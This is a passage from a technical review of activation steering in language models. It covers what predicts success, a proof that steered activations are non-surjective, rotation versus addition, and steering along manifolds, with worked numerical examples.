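The first predictor of whether steering will work is how well the training pairs agree. Each pair gives a difference between two activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Suppose two pairs give the differences (4, 3) and (4, −3). Their average is (4, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with that average. If the differences are (1.4, 4.8) and (1.4, −4.8) instead, the average is (1.4, 0) and the cosine similarity is only 0.28. All four differences have length 5, but the second two mostly cancel out.

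If the differences all have the same length, their average cosine similarity to the vector equals the vector's length divided by theirs. In Llama 2, individual differences were typically about twice as long as the vector for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, which corresponds to an average cosine of roughly 0.5. For the hardest behaviours, they were typically more than four times as long, which corresponds to an average cosine of less than 0.25.

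The second predictor is how well the two sets of examples separate along the vector:

d′ = |mean with the behaviour − mean without it| / √(average of the two variances)

Suppose the two sets of activations have means of 5 and 1. If both standard deviations are 1, d′ is 4. If both are 4, d′ is 1 and the sets overlap heavily, so one fixed shift pushes some activations too far and others not far enough.

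Across the 36 behaviours, higher directional agreement and better separation were both associated with larger average effects and fewer questions moving the wrong way. Relative to their average, the lengths of the differences varied about as much for behaviours that were easy to steer as for those that were hard. The study therefore concludes that inconsistent direction is the main problem. A single vector is a good approximation only when every input needs roughly the same shift.

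Even the hard behaviours separated completely along a direction fitted by linear discriminant analysis, a standard classification method, but this does not show that a better steering direction was available. The study fitted and checked the direction on the same 1,000 activations, and a plane can almost always split 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions perfectly, whatever their labels.

A difference in means can also miss a real distinction. Suppose a feature is 3 or −3 equally often when the behaviour is present, and 1 or −1 equally often when it is absent. Both sets average zero, so the steering vector has no component along the feature. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) computes the difference after a random nonlinear expansion of the activations, which can pick up such differences in spread.

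### Can the output use the direction?

A concept can be easy to detect at a layer where steering has no effect. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the logit lens to look for a better predictor of where steering works. The lens applies the unembedding to an intermediate activation as if it came from the last layer. Billa's score is the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct next token first, and computing it requires no training.

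The main test used 24 concepts, each with two possible answers and prompts in a consistent format. In five models, the highest score at any layer correlated strongly with the largest rise in the target token's probability (rank correlation 0.86 to 0.91). For continents, the score reached 0.70 and steering raised the probability by 0.77 in Llama-8B. Concepts related to odd and even numbers mostly scored below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

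The score also helped to choose a layer to steer. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained linear classifier was more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. A vector from London towards Paris also had no effect at layer 13, the middle of the network, but at layer 22 it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

Billa argues that a vector works if the unembedding turns it into a high score for the target token. This is plausible for late layers, where few blocks remain to change the vector before the output, so raising the score of "Paris" there is close to editing the output directly. The explanation also limits where the result applies, because a trait such as honesty has no single target token.

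The correlation is partly due to concepts that score near zero and don't respond to steering. Among concepts scoring above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and 0.84 to 0.93 in three others. In a separate group of tasks with different formats, it was only 0.18 and not significant. The highest-scoring layer worked almost as well as the best layer on four of five tasks, but on geography it had only 0.1 per cent of the best layer's effect.

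### Activations that no prompt can produce

A common explanation for incoherent text is that steering creates off-distribution activations, which the later layers never learned to process. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that adding a steering vector almost surely produces an activation that no prompt would produce exactly. The title refers to the map from prompts to activations, which does not reach the steered ones. The proof makes four assumptions:

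- The number of possible prompts is finite, because the vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- The network uses real-analytic functions, which are smooth enough to equal their own Taylor series around every point. GELU qualifies, but ReLU does not.
- The weights started as random draws from a continuous distribution and then went through a finite number of training steps.
- The steering vector is either random or a difference in means with at least two prompts in each set.

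For any two fixed prompts, the squared distance between the steered activation on one and the unsteered activation on the other is a real-analytic function of the weights (and of the steering vector, if that is random). Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Mishra and colleagues show that the distance is not zero everywhere, so with randomly drawn weights the two activations match with probability zero. Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair matches is also zero. They also prove that if someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

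Researchers searched for prompts that would reproduce steered activations in three models with roughly 1 billion parameters or fewer. The search tried every token in the vocabulary at each position, but considered only prompts as long as the original. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token for steered ones. The nearest match was usually the original prompt or something very close to it, and running that prompt gave an ordinary, unsteered answer.

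The theorem does not explain incoherence, because it concerns only whether some text produces exactly the edited activation. The activations that texts can produce are finitely many points in a continuous space, so even an edit too small to change a single word of the output almost surely creates an activation that no text produces. Later layers may still process it well. For example, replacing LLaMA2's massive activations with their averages did no measurable harm, although no single text is likely to produce exactly those averages.

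Coherence depends on how far an edit moves the activation from ordinary ones and how strongly later layers respond to the change. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. Their proof also doesn't cover quantized models, although they found no matches in an experiment with one.

The result does support the narrower point that when steering produces some behaviour, a prompt may not be able to put the model in the same internal state. A prompt might still produce the same behaviour through different activations.

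### Length and angle

Adding a vector usually changes an activation's length as well as its direction, and the same vector turns a short activation further than a long one. Here we add 3 units along the direction v = (1, 0):

| Activation | Length | After addition | New length | Cosine with v | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 4 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.60 | 37° |
| (0, 12) | 12 | (3, 12) | 12.4 | 0.24 | 14° |

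Turning the long activation by 37° would take 9 units, which gives (9, 12), with length 15. Both activations then grow by a quarter. In general, raising the cosine from c to γ by addition multiplies the length by

√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²)

because addition leaves the part at right angles to v unchanged. Rotation reaches the same direction without changing the length. It turns (0, 4) into (2.4, 3.2), which shrinks the perpendicular part from 4 to 3.2.

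*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) compared six ways of steering by adding a vector to activations or rotating them, using seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. Classifiers detected these concepts about equally well from full activations and from activations scaled to length 1, but classifiers given only the length did little better than chance. So the concepts are encoded in the direction of the activation, which is the main argument for rotation.

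Rotation keeps the length of the activations fixed, but this did not make the text more fluent. When rotation and addition gave every token the same high cosine with the concept, rotation raised perplexity much more. At a cosine of 0.7, multiplying the rotated activations by 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Scores for the target concept varied by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across the multipliers. The largest multiplier tested was 1.2, so a larger one might work even better.

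Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly steered activation of fixed length has too little capacity left for other information. This is doubtful because normalisation gives the next block the same input with or without the factor of 1.2. The factor only makes later additions to the residual stream about a sixth smaller relative to the activation. The longer activation may help by diluting what later blocks add in response to the unusual input, but Aparin and Gaintseva did not test this.

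Two other comparisons suggest that changes in activation length don't fully explain incoherent text. Adding one fixed vector to every token's activation and then restoring the original lengths gave much the same result as adding the vector alone. Rotating every token's activation by the same angle also preserves length, but at high strengths it raised perplexity much more.

Adding a fixed vector barely turns a long activation, but a fixed rotation turns it as far as it turns shorter ones. Attention in many models depends on the first token's exceptionally long activation, so rotating that activation too far may account for part of the damage.

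*Spherical Steering* (2026) rotates each activation towards a target direction along the shortest arc, and uses a gate to adjust the strength according to the model's uncertainty. It improved on addition by about 10 per cent on three multiple-choice tests while preserving the quality of open-ended text. The gate may account for some of the gain.

*Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within one fixed plane, which does not change their components outside it. If the activation is (0, 4, 3) and the target lies along the first axis, rotating directly towards the target until the cosine between them is 0.6 gives (3, 3.2, 2.4), which shrinks both other coordinates. Rotating by the same angle, about 37°, within the plane of the first two axes gives (2.4, 3.2, 3), which keeps the third coordinate at 3.

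### Following the curve of ordinary activations

Steering by adding a vector or by rotation doesn't account for where ordinary activations lie. For example, language models represent the days of the week on a circle. If the circle has a radius of 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from every day, whereas the midpoint of the arc lies on the circle between Tuesday and Wednesday.

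In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering along a manifold (a smooth curve or surface, possibly in many dimensions) gives more natural results than steering along a straight line. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with points along either the curve or a straight line between two answers.

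Along the curve, probability moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day near the midpoint. The table shows how far the outputs strayed from those of the unsteered model, added up along each path (lower is more natural):

| Task | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
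| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The researchers also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the output change in a natural order. For days of the week, the curve accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the paths they found, compared with 42 per cent for a straight line. The pattern held for the other three tasks, though it was weaker for ages.

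Both routes start and end at the same points, so the gain applies to partial steering, not the final result. The method also needs labelled answers with a known order. The outputs were single tokens from a short list, so the experiment did not measure whether longer text stays coherent. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that curved geometry also explains the incoherence caused by ordinary steering vectors, but they leave concepts such as sycophancy to future work.

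In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) learn distances between activations from differences in the model's outputs, so they don't need to label each prompt. On the same four tasks, their paths were more natural than either the straight line or the fitted curve for days and months, but not for letters and ages. They claim only that a smooth surface is a useful approximation, not that activations truly lie on one.

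### Which explanation fits?

Badly estimated vectors from poor training prompts are unlikely to be the main reason steering fails. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested seven prompt formats, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 across formats, yet no format was clearly best. With every format, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29 to 43 per cent of questions, and mostly the same behaviours were hard to steer. For these behaviours, there may be no single vector that works.

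Which individual questions responded well varied much more between formats. For some pairs of formats, the questions that responded best to one vector tended to respond worst to the other. This counts against the idea that certain questions can't be steered at all.

Some failures come from steering at the wrong strength. Hsu and colleagues kept the same vectors and improved results by learning the strengths. But learned strengths also made random vectors work well, so the improvement doesn't show that the original direction was right and only the strength was wrong.

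Excessive steering strength has broader support than curvature as an explanation for incoherent text. Across many methods, including conceptors and added vectors, text tends to become repetitive as the intervention grows. If the cause is that steering cuts across a curve, outputs should be least natural partway along and recover near the destination. The weekday experiment shows that pattern, but in tests of tone and honesty, text more often gets steadily worse. Curvature could still contribute in those tests, because a straight line that continues past its destination also leaves the curve.

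The hardest explanations to tell apart are curved geometry and context-dependent meaning, where the same direction has different effects depending on the rest of the activation. Both predict that the activation differences between training pairs will point in different directions. If a model represents the weekdays as a perfectly regular circle, the step to the next day points in a different direction from each day, and the seven steps add up to zero. A difference-in-means vector for "one day later" would therefore be zero, even though the model represents the days in perfect order. Low agreement among training pairs shows that one vector won't work, but not which of the two causes is responsible.
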